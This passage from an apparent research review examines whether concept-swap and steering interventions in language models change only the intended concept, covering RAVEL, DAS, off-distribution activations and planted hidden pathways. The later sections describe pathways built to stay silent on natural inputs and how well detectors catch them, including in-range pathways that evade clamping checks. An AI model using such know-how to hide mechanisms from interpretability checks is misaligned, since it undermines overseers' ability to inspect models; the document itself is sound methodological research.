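A smaller reproduction, *JLence*, found that one France-to-China swap changed small Qwen and Gemma models' answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same edit also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. That model's "France" direction seems to have represented something closer to "European country".

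### The same swap in two places

Zahedi and colleagues tested for leakage without comparing two kinds of swap. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it the Dallas prompt and others like it, using only questions that the model answered correctly, 25 about US cities and 30 about cities elsewhere. They made the swap at one token position and one layer at a time. They could read the state, Texas, at the token "Dallas" and later at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

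| What the experimenters swapped | New capital, US cities | New capital, world cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| The same, with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| The city itself | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

If the direction for "California" contained "Sacramento", inserting it at the last token should have pushed the model towards "Sacramento". But on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California". The swap produced the capital only when it was made at the city's name and before about layer 25, after which the last token no longer depended on information from that position. The model therefore seems to look up the capital from the state. The test is not conclusive, because a strong "California" signal at the last token could mask a weaker "Sacramento" signal.

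Other US results also suggest two steps. Swapping the state worked better than swapping the city. If the model went directly from Dallas to Austin, swapping the city should work at least as well. When the model got a question wrong, it often gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for a question about Tampa. At the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases.

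With cities elsewhere, by contrast, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country did in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorized which capital goes with which city. The swap still succeeded on 98% of the questions about these cities, so a near-perfect success rate can occur even where the order suggests a shortcut. The experimenters also made these swaps at four times the basic strength, which may have been enough to override whatever the model was doing before.

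### Questions that leave no shortcut

Researchers can also choose questions that make shortcuts less likely. One prompt in *JLence* asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The tower is in Paris, so the model can get the right answer from the landmark alone, and the lens unsurprisingly shows "Paris" and "France" side by side. In another experiment, Zahedi and colleagues avoided this by asking about the Sydney Opera House, which is not in Australia's capital, Canberra.

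Yang and colleagues applied the principle systematically in SOCRATES (2025), a set of two-hop questions from which they removed cases where the subject and the final answer were likely to occur together in training text. They then measured how often models that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the steps. The best models did so about 80% of the time when the intermediate was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Models can therefore combine two facts through a country even when they are unlikely to have memorized the connection. But the low rate for years shows that findings about countries, which are also the concepts that swap most reliably, may not generalize.

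A stricter method uses invented facts. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, so that no earlier text could have linked the subject to the answer. When the models learned the two facts from separate documents, they failed to combine them. They did better when both facts appeared in the same document, but then a model might learn the connection between subject and answer directly. These findings suggest that correct answers to familiar two-hop questions can make a model seem better at chaining facts than it is.

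In 2025, researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, which gave them control over everything in the training data. The models learned to answer questions requiring two, three or four hops without writing out the steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The need for extra layers is consistent with each hop using the result of the one before it. If the models had looked everything up in parallel, longer chains should not have required deeper networks.

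These question sets address shortcuts from the subject to the answer, such as from "champagne" to "Paris", but they do not prevent overlap between the intermediate and the answer. Even with invented facts, a model that learns that a fictional woman was born in a fictional town may come to represent the two in similar directions. Swapping her for someone else could then also introduce that person's town. Researchers using such questions would still need to compare the intermediate swap with a swap of the answer.

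## Does the swap change only the intended concept?

Replacing "spider" with "ant" should leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including the request for a number of legs. But the swap may also alter other concepts, so that the new answer has some other cause. Or it may replace only part of the "spider" concept and leave the rest in place. Correcting one error tends to worsen the other, because editing more of the activation to capture the whole concept usually disturbs more of the neighboring concepts.

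### Overlapping directions

An activation with 4,096 entries can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent many more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Most overlaps can be tiny, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. A model can therefore fit in a great many directions that hardly interfere, as long as few are active at once. Related concepts overlap far more. In the looped model that Wang and Reid studied, the average cosine similarity between the directions for two animals was 0.39. J-lens directions cannot all be perpendicular either, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines one for every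 token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions.

Suppose that "spider" and "ant" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a third direction, for "termite", has a cosine of 0.2 with "spider" and 0.5 with "ant". The activation contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and nothing else that overlaps with "termite". Its reading for "termite", meaning its dot product with that direction, is

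3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The swap changes the coordinates from (3, 0.5) to (0.5, 3), and the reading becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.6.

The reading for "termite" has nearly doubled, although the researcher did not change it directly. The pseudoinverse in the swap formula does not prevent this, because it separates "spider" and "ant" only from each other. A researcher could add "termite" to the calculation and hold its reading constant, but could not do the same for every concept, because holding 4,096 independent readings constant would fix the whole activation and make any swap impossible.

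Some changes of this kind are correct. If the third concept were "insect", its reading should rise when "ant" replaces "spider", because an ant is an insect and a spider is not. The arithmetic is the same whether a change is interference or a proper consequence of the new concept, so researchers have to look at the model's answers, not just its activations, to distinguish the two.

A swap can also easily make the opposite error, leaving much of the original concept in place, when the researcher's direction only roughly matches the one the model uses. Suppose the model represents "spider" along (0.6, 0.8), but the researcher has found (1, 0). An activation with 5 units of "spider" is (3, 4). Deleting everything along the researcher's direction leaves (0, 4), which still has 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units along the model's direction, or 64% of the original. In general, the share that remains is 1 − cos²θ,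 where θ is the angle between the two directions. A swap along this direction adds some "ant" to an activation that still contains most of its "spider", and the answer depends on which of them has more influence on the later layers.

### RAVEL

Researchers measure off-target effects by making a swap and then asking the model about things the swap should not have changed. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

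A method first has to find the part of the activation that holds one attribute, such as the continent. The benchmark then takes a prompt like "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The same replacement on a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should still produce "French". Two scores summarize the results:

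Cause = the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to its new value;

Iso = the share of swaps that leave an untargeted attribute at its old value, averaged over the other attributes.

The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested methods on Llama2-7B, editing the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They scored each method on entities and on prompts held out from training.

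| Method | Disentangle score, unseen entities | Disentangle score, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would have a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of about 100%, for an average of 50%. The sparse autoencoder was therefore slightly worse than no intervention. This may be partly because an autoencoder reconstructs the activation imperfectly, which can change the model's answers before anyone swaps a feature.

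Ordinary DAS trains only on whether the targeted attribute changes, so it is not penalized for changing other attributes too. Swapping the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Training on both scores greatly reduced such effects, but no method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that learn from labelled examples failed on these same pairs, which suggests that the entanglement is in the model rather than in any particular method. For the country, the best method's Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a swap at an earlier layer is more likely to change other attributes too.

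As the methods used more dimensions, their Cause scores usually rose and their Iso scores fell. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the researcher swapped a large part of the activation.

### What later tests found

*MIB* includes a version of the city task for newer models, in which half the swaps should change the answer and half should not. Doing nothing would again score about 50%. For a city's country, DAS at its best layer scored 67% on Gemma-2 and 64% on Llama 3.1. Selecting among the raw entries of the activation scored 65% and 59%, and selecting among sparse autoencoder features scored 56% and 57%. DAS scored much higher for the continent, at 85% and 83%.

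More flexible searches improve on this. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to edit, and constructs a 128-dimensional subspace of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The method achieved the best RAVEL results so far on Llama3-8B, partly because it does not assume that the information is at the last token of the name. However, a search this flexible may add information to the model instead of finding it there.

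Like the mismatched "spider" direction, a sparse autoencoder feature may not match the intended concept. The autoencoder may split one concept across several features, or a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its role. Swapping one feature then changes only part of the concept. *C²R* (2026) introduced a training method that reduces both faults, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same as the baseline's. Reducing these faults therefore does not necessarily make swaps more specific.

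RAVEL may also reward the wrong behaviour. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the test to sparse autoencoders, for example counts it as a success if a model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the local language. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese. RAVEL also counts it as an error if changing a city's country changes its continent, even though the country determines the continent.

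This question is even more pressing for swaps of an intermediate inference. RAVEL keeps the entity and changes one attribute, whereas the spider experiment replaces the entity itself. That swap should change the model's answers about how many legs the animal has, whether it is an insect and whether it spins webs. The model should still answer the same question and interpret the rest of the prompt as before. An ant that kept most of a spider's attributes would be a sign of a failed swap, even though a low Iso score would be a fault in a method for editing a city's continent. Researchers who use RAVEL's scores for these swaps must therefore first decide which answers should change.

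### Side effects of steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, rather than exchange it for another. Researchers have tested steering on open-ended text, so it provides broader evidence about off-target effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or initiative. Another model then scored every response on 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

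For each steered behaviour, 22 to 33 of the tested pairs (33% to 50%) showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects were not a general result of disturbing the model. Many came from a single pattern, in which responses became either longer and more elaborate or terser.

The overlap between two directions predicted these effects poorly. Even the best variant of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effects often were not. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The calculation for "termite" therefore gives the immediate change in a reading, but not how later layers will process that change.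 A small overlap doesn't guarantee a small side effect. Ong and colleagues found that a direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it would affect refusal.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma-2 models. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and no steering method beat asking for the behaviour in the prompt when both effectiveness and side effects were considered. Weak steering sometimes improved performance on unrelated measures, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the steering direction overlaps with particular concepts, since a general disturbance should have much the same effect in both directions.

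These rates do not carry over directly to concept swaps, because a behaviour such as thoroughness affects nearly every sentence of a response, while a swap on the spider prompt only has to change one word. But a researcher who checked only that word would miss most of what these studies measured.

### Controls

The most common control is a random change of equal size. For a J-lens swap, the experimenter calculates how far the swap moves the activation at each position and layer, then moves it the same distance in a random direction. If the answer stays at 8, the size of the edit does not explain the 6. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction has almost no overlap with any particular concept, and the steering results show that such directions have little effect. Swapping two other animals, or deleting the direction of an unrelated word, is a harder test because these edits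 involve concepts the model can use.

Researchers can test for off-target effects more directly by asking questions whose answers do not depend on the swapped concept. After replacing "spider" with "ant", they could ask about another animal in the same prompt, or check that the model still answers with a number when the question asks for one. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) recommends including properties closely related to the target, where interference is most likely, and repeating the checks on prompts that differ from those used to develop the method. It found that earlier studies had almost entirely neglected to repeat the checks on different prompts.

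Tests of next-token prediction on ordinary text can reveal side effects that targeted questions miss. When the Anthropic team deleted the ten most active J-lens directions while the model read ordinary documents, its predictions at most positions changed much less than they did on two-hop questions. In a set of fourteen tasks, even the heaviest deletion had almost no effect on judging grammar or finding an answer in a passage. But on translation, summarization, analogies and simple ciphers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Deleting ten directions is a much cruder edit than exchanging two, so a swap should do less damage, but these results indicate which tasks to check for it.

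An unchanged answer can also be misleading. In another experiment by the Anthropic team, Claude read eleven passages whose lines all wrapped at about the same width, so it had to track the number of characters in a line to continue a passage properly. The team swapped J-lens directions to change any count in the forties to the corresponding count in the sixties. In one case, Claude's stated count changed from 46 to 65, and when asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it still broke the line in the same place.

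If the swap had made Claude represent longer lines, Claude should have broken them later, but the line break did not change. Number words did not appear in the lens at all while Claude was continuing the text, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. Claude evidently kept the count in some other form, which the swap missed. By RAVEL's standard, this result might look like a well-isolated swap, because good isolation and incomplete capture can both leave a behavior unchanged. Telling them apart requires knowing what ought to change.

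### How much of a concept the J-lens captures

The Anthropic team's experiment splitting its separately built representation of each intermediate into two parts also measures incomplete capture. The J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens directions, held only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 60% for an ordinary J-lens swap. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team held the J-space coordinates at their original values. With 90 prompts, the figure for each part is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the gap between 61% and 28% is too large to attribute to that uncertainty. The J-space component's larger effect is not due to size alone, because it also appeared in a related test where the team rescaled both parts to the same magnitude. Claude had to think of an item in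 some category and then name it. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The low share of variance is less surprising than it sounds. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens selects may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. The lens selects directions for their effects on later layers, whereas variance measures only how much the activations move along a direction. This selection also made it likely that the J-space component would strongly affect the model's output. The new finding is that these directions also influence the second step of a two-hop question.

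The fall to 6% helps explain the 28%. When the team swaps the remainder, later layers can apparently use it to infer the new concept and write that concept into the J-space, where it affects the answer. Holding the J-space coordinates constant blocks this route and removes most of the effect. But the original values of those coordinates represent the old concept, so holding them constant at every layer also maintains a strong "spider" signal that competes with any "ant" information in the remainder. The drop to 6% is therefore good evidence that the remainder works mainly through the J-space, but weaker evidence that it could not affect the answer by another route if there were no competing signal.

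The remainder may have other effects that a test of the top answer would miss. Viswanath made a similar split in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and injected the parts separately. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model never named a concept injected through the remainder. Yet the injection raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21, multiplying its probability by about a billion, presumably from a minute starting value. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, identified the concept almost every time. A researcher who looked only at the first model's reports would have missed these effects. However, the injections were artificial, so they don't show what the remainder does on an ordinary prompt.

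The J-lens is also limited because its vocabulary contains only single tokens. A concept like "the animal's preferred prey" has no direction of its own, and neither does a country whose name the model splits into several tokens. The 25 directions can at best approximate such a concept with related words, and whatever they miss ends up in the remainder. The remainder may therefore mix information that the model doesn't use for the question, such as a word's grammatical role, with parts of the intermediate inference that no single word expresses. The component test can't determine how much of each the remainder contains.

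### Swapping larger sets of directions

If one word captures too little of a concept, one remedy is to use more words. Huang and Wang tried this with models that answer questions about images. They showed one, Qwen3-VL-8B, the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. The model had to recognize Canada before it could answer "Ottawa".

Swapping the J-lens directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer to "Australia" when it was asked which country the flag represented, but it still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital. The model also represented Canada through words such as "Canadian", "maple" and the country's Chinese name, and swapping the direction for "Canada" left these largely in place.

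Huang and Wang therefore chose a larger set of directions for each country and replaced the part of the activation in the span of those directions with the corresponding part from a run on the other flag. With 25 directions for each country, the answer became "Canberra". Across 50 flags, the choice of words mattered more than their number. Using different forms and translations of the country's name, about eight directions per country, redirected the answers to fewer than half of the capital questions. Using five directions chosen to reconstruct the activation as closely as possible redirected nearly all of them. They excluded words for the capitals from these sets, which makes the swap less likely to insert the answer directly, but the remaining directions could still overlap with it.

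Swapping a larger set of directions makes it less clear what the researcher has changed. For Canada, the five directions with the largest weights included "maple" and the fragments ".c" and "bc". All of them may belong to the model's concept of Canada, or some may be associations that happen to be active on the same flag. Larger sets give more control in either case, but they make the claim that "Canada" caused the answer vaguer.

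In the most extreme version of the swap, Huang and Wang replaced the whole state at every layer of the language part of the model with the state from a run that used the same question but a different flag. This produced the target answer every time, on seven different questions about the country and on harder ones about its capital. That result was practically guaranteed, because copying the entire state also copied the other run's finished answer. The perfect success rate is a ceiling for the other methods, but it doesn't show where the model represents the country.

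All seven questions in the broader test depended on the country, so every answer should have changed. The test could therefore detect a swap that changed too little, but not one that changed too much. In one trial, replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the model's answers for the capital from Dublin to Tunis and for the currency from the euro to the Tunisian dinar, but its answers for the internet domain and telephone code did not become Tunisia's. A question about the colors of the flag, or about another object in the picture, would have helped show whether the larger sets also altered answers that should have stayed the same.

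Editing more did have a drawback in another of their methods, which deleted every direction in the old country's set and added an average direction for the new country. Larger sets suppressed the old capital more strongly, but they also made the new capital less likely and lowered the success rate. Removing more of the old concept helps only if the edit adds the new one just as completely.

Even the larger sets of directions left much of the original support for the answer intact. Huang and Wang ran the same questions with a plain grey image in place of the flag, and the model could not answer them correctly. Copying the part of the activation covered by 35 country directions from the flag run into the grey run restored the right capital about 85% of the time. But when they copied the grey run's values into the flag run, the model usually still gave the right capital. The country directions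 were both necessary and sufficient on only 15% of the questions. With 25 directions, the larger models in all three families they tested depended on the selected directions less often than the smaller ones did.

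## Is the altered state one the model could reach by itself?

After a swap, the activation contains "ant" alongside everything the model had computed about an animal that spins webs. Ordinary text may never produce this combination. The later layers were trained only on activations that text produces, so we can't be sure how they respond to others. If the altered activation is off-distribution, meaning the model doesn't produce it on ordinary inputs, the answer 6 may come from a computation the model never otherwise performs.

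The altered state unavoidably differs somewhat from those the model reaches by itself, because usually no prompt changes only the intermediate inference. It is hard to tell which kinds of difference invalidate the conclusion.

### Two natural states can combine into an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circle. Suppose the natural activations for some class have two entries and fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Two of them lie on the edge, at (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is

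√(r² + r²) = r√2.

The patched activation is about 41% further out than any natural one. It combines entries that are individually common but never occur together in a natural activation.

If the natural activations form a convex region, some patch between two of them will land outside it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such a box contains every combination of values within its ranges. Rotating the activations first, as DAS does, helps only if they form a box in the rotated coordinates. That would require the variables to vary independently, which an animal and its typical properties do not. The proof shows that some patches must leave the natural region, but not how many or how far.

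Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three techniques on Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two conditions, passing an activation through a sparse autoencoder and back, and swapping with Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task. They compared the altered activations with their natural counterparts using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. All three techniques produced larger distances than those between two sets of natural activations. The autoencoder did so through reconstruction error alone, since no concept had been edited. Grant and colleagues add that these distances show only that the activations diverge, not that conclusions drawn with the methods are wrong.

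### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edited state's divergence from the states a model reaches by itself doesn't undermine a claim about a layer's output if it has no effect on that output. In the simplest case, the edit adds a vector v to the hidden state h, and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, so W(h + v) = Wh. In another case, later layers may depend only on the sign of some entry. Changing that entry from 5 to 2 may create a combination of values that no input produces, but the output stays the same.

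Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs but that an intervention can switch on. The dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues constructed is one example. Grant and colleagues give another, in which an ordinary-looking edit does the damage. Their network reads four entries, passes them through three units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and chooses class A if the units' sum is positive. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit computes

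h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄,

which is zero or negative for all four, so this unit is always silent.

The average of the A activations minus the average of the B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay inactive, so the network chooses A entirely through a unit that no natural input activates. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also produces A, but through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use. A researcher looking only at the network's answers would see both cases as the same success.

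As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In the first case the network then no longer chooses A, which they take as confirmation that the success depended on divergence. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is halfway between the two natural A activations but isn't natural itself, and the network doesn't classify it as A. The safeguard moves the activation in the second case to the same point, so it also removes the success that used an ordinary unit.

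An edit can also cause a dormant behavioral change, which appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the third unit's extra 0.5 leaves the answer at A while a context value is below 0.75, but above that the network switches to a third class. Without the edit, the context value would have to reach at least 1 for the network to switch. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits diverge and repeat them in varied contexts.

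Whether divergence is pernicious depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is no objection to the control claim, but it defeats the mechanism claim.

### Keeping edits near natural activations

One remedy is to penalize divergence while searching for the direction to swap. For each swap, Grant and colleagues collect natural inputs on which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average their activations. With h′ as the altered activation and h_CL as this average, the counterfactual latent loss is

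L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL).

They multiply this by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS loss. On the Alpaca task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA.

Computing the loss requires natural examples of the state the swap is meant to create. The Alpaca data contained few, so Grant and colleagues generated prompts to produce more. For the spider example, one could average the model's states over prompts that imply an ant and ask how many legs it has, but none of those prompts would mention spinning webs.

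Grant and colleagues also tried penalizing divergence only within the subspaces assigned to the variables, in a small network trained to sort artificial data into ten classes. The penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 0.99 in both cases. In a harder test, they learned the subspaces on some classes and applied them to others. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the swaps transferred. The runs came from three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of this relationship. They also acknowledge that the loss reduces all divergence, not only the pernicious kind.

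Other researchers change the path of the edit. If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Edits that followed a surface fitted to the model's activations gave outputs resembling its ordinary ones, while straight-line edits did not. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for edits meant to shift a model's predictions from one distribution of numbers to another. A complete swap is less exposed to this problem than one that stops short or overshoots, because it aims for the far end of the line, which is on the curve.

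### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Liu and Chen planted their hidden pathways in four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations and used the results to test methods for detecting such pathways.

The models had two tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, they continued phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, they continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The interventions moved the subject's number or gender from one prompt to another.

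To plant a pathway, Liu and Chen chose a perceptron layer after the site of the intervention and recorded its input x at the last token on every benchmark prompt. A planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where u is a chosen direction and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·x on any of those prompts. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and shifts the answer. Each configuration had 24 such units. Half used directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so that an exaggerated but otherwise ordinary change could trigger them. The other half used directions in which natural inputs hardly vary.

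The pathways came in four families, which differ in how they affect the model:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each of them within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

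To label the interventions, Liu and Chen repeat each one with the planted units switched off. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when those units are on.

### Why distance is a poor guide

One way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the lowest and highest average across models and tasks.

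| Method | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each direction normally varies | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part of the edit to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
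| Projecting onto nearby natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbor distance scored below chance for every model and every family, because wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can switch the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. This may partly reflect their design, since they set the thresholds just beyond the natural range and gave the units strong effects. Overshooting a threshold by one natural standard deviation shifts the log-odds between the answers by about 3. Distance might do better with weaker pathways.

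Distance also cannot separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At that setting, the distance measures also flagged 93 to 100% of the harmless edits, which later layers ignored.

These results count against a check already in use. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One of its tools flags a patch whose Mahalanobis distance from natural activations is large, then labels the divergence harmless if the patch had little effect and pernicious if it had a large one. A successful swap has a large effect by definition, so the tool would label every successful swap far from natural activations pernicious, and it would not flag a swap that stays close to them but succeeds through the wrong mechanism.

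### Looking downstream

The better detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), ignores the altered activation and examines what happens after it. Liu and Chen record the range of each later perceptron neuron at the last token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every such neuron to its range. If m is the chosen answer's lead over the other answer before clamping, m_c its lead afterwards, and m_n the median lead on natural prompts, then

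HPC = max(0, m − m_c) / m_n.

Suppose an intervention gives "she" a lead of 4, clamping reduces the lead to 1, and a typical natural lead is 3. The HPC is then (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, which means that activity outside the natural ranges contributed as much to the decision as a typical natural lead. Divergence that doesn't affect later layers has an HPC of zero, because clamping it doesn't change the lead.

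HPC worked well on the first three families, but these were easy cases. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. The real test is in-range pathways, where no single neuron leaves its range, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on these in the three larger models. Projecting each layer's activity onto similar natural activity before clamping raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, this method reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where no detector was reliably better than chance.

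Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the memorized-phrase case, where the swap makes layers retrieve an ant's number of legs, as they do on other prompts whose answer is 6. All later neurons could stay in their natural ranges for that answer, individually and in combination, even though the model never used this retrieval on the original prompt. A natural-looking computation is therefore necessary for the mechanism claim but not sufficient.

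### Searching for a direction finds the pathways

DAS searches for directions whose swaps work, regardless of why they work. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and measured how many of the successful swaps got more than half of their margin from those pathways.

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
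| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

These figures cover the three families that are visible in single neurons. In-range pathways accounted for far fewer successes, at most 25% on the gender task. The difference between the tasks suggests that DAS uses a planted pathway when it is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low figures on the agreement task to a strong natural signal.

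On GPT-2, they also added a penalty to DAS for pushing activity in later perceptron layers away from its natural pattern. On the gender task, the share of successes dominated by planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty acts on the layers after the edit, where a hidden pathway would appear.

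The penalty did not help when the search had nothing genuine to find. In restricted DAS, Liu and Chen barred the search from the 32 directions along which activations vary most and from the direction that ordinary DAS had found. Some swaps still succeeded on the gender task, but even with the penalty, 92 to 100% of those successes depended mainly on planted pathways.

### What the check finds in unmodified models

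Planted pathways show that an intervention can go wrong but don't measure how often this happens, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the same four models without planted units. They added a task in which the model works out who receives something in a sentence about two people. For whole-activation patches, average differences and DAS, the share of successes with an HPC above 1 was at most 0.8% for any model and task, and it was zero in Qwen. These interventions included average differences at up to five times their normal size and DAS swaps at up to four times.

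Restricted DAS gave different results in the two models. In Pythia-6.9B, when the search excluded only one main direction and the one that ordinary DAS had found, none of its 2,232 successes across the three tasks had an HPC above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in defense of DAS. But in Qwen, about 30% of the successes on agreement exceeded 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four), as did 12 to 14% on the gender task. All of these occurred at the last token, where ordinary DAS had produced only two such cases in 808 successes. The neurons involved were normally active but had been driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because they can't confirm the mechanism without planted units, and clamping may exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to it.

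The low figures for standard methods are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. HPC also covers only perceptron neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier position. In the two largest models, it examined only every second layer. All the tasks had two possible answers, and no one has run this check on a two-hop swap such as spider to ant, or on models as large as those in Anthropic's experiments.

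### How strong may a swap be?

The basic J-lens swap only exchanges two amounts, such as 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", which limits how far it can change the activation. If the model represents the two animals about equally strongly on prompts that imply them, neither amount is unusual. Doubling the strength doubles the change, so "spider" falls by 5 to −2 and "ant" rises by 5 to 5.5, almost twice the original amount of "spider". The amount of "spider" is now negative, whereas *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the space of such concepts using only positive amounts.

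Doubling the strength produced 25 more successes in the 192 trials. These successes are therefore good evidence of control, but weaker evidence about mechanism than the original 76. The same caution applies to the swaps Zahedi and colleagues made at four times the basic strength, and to the Texas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Grant and colleagues cite the Lindsey study as an example of multiplying features by as much as 15, and say it may have pushed activations well outside their natural distribution.

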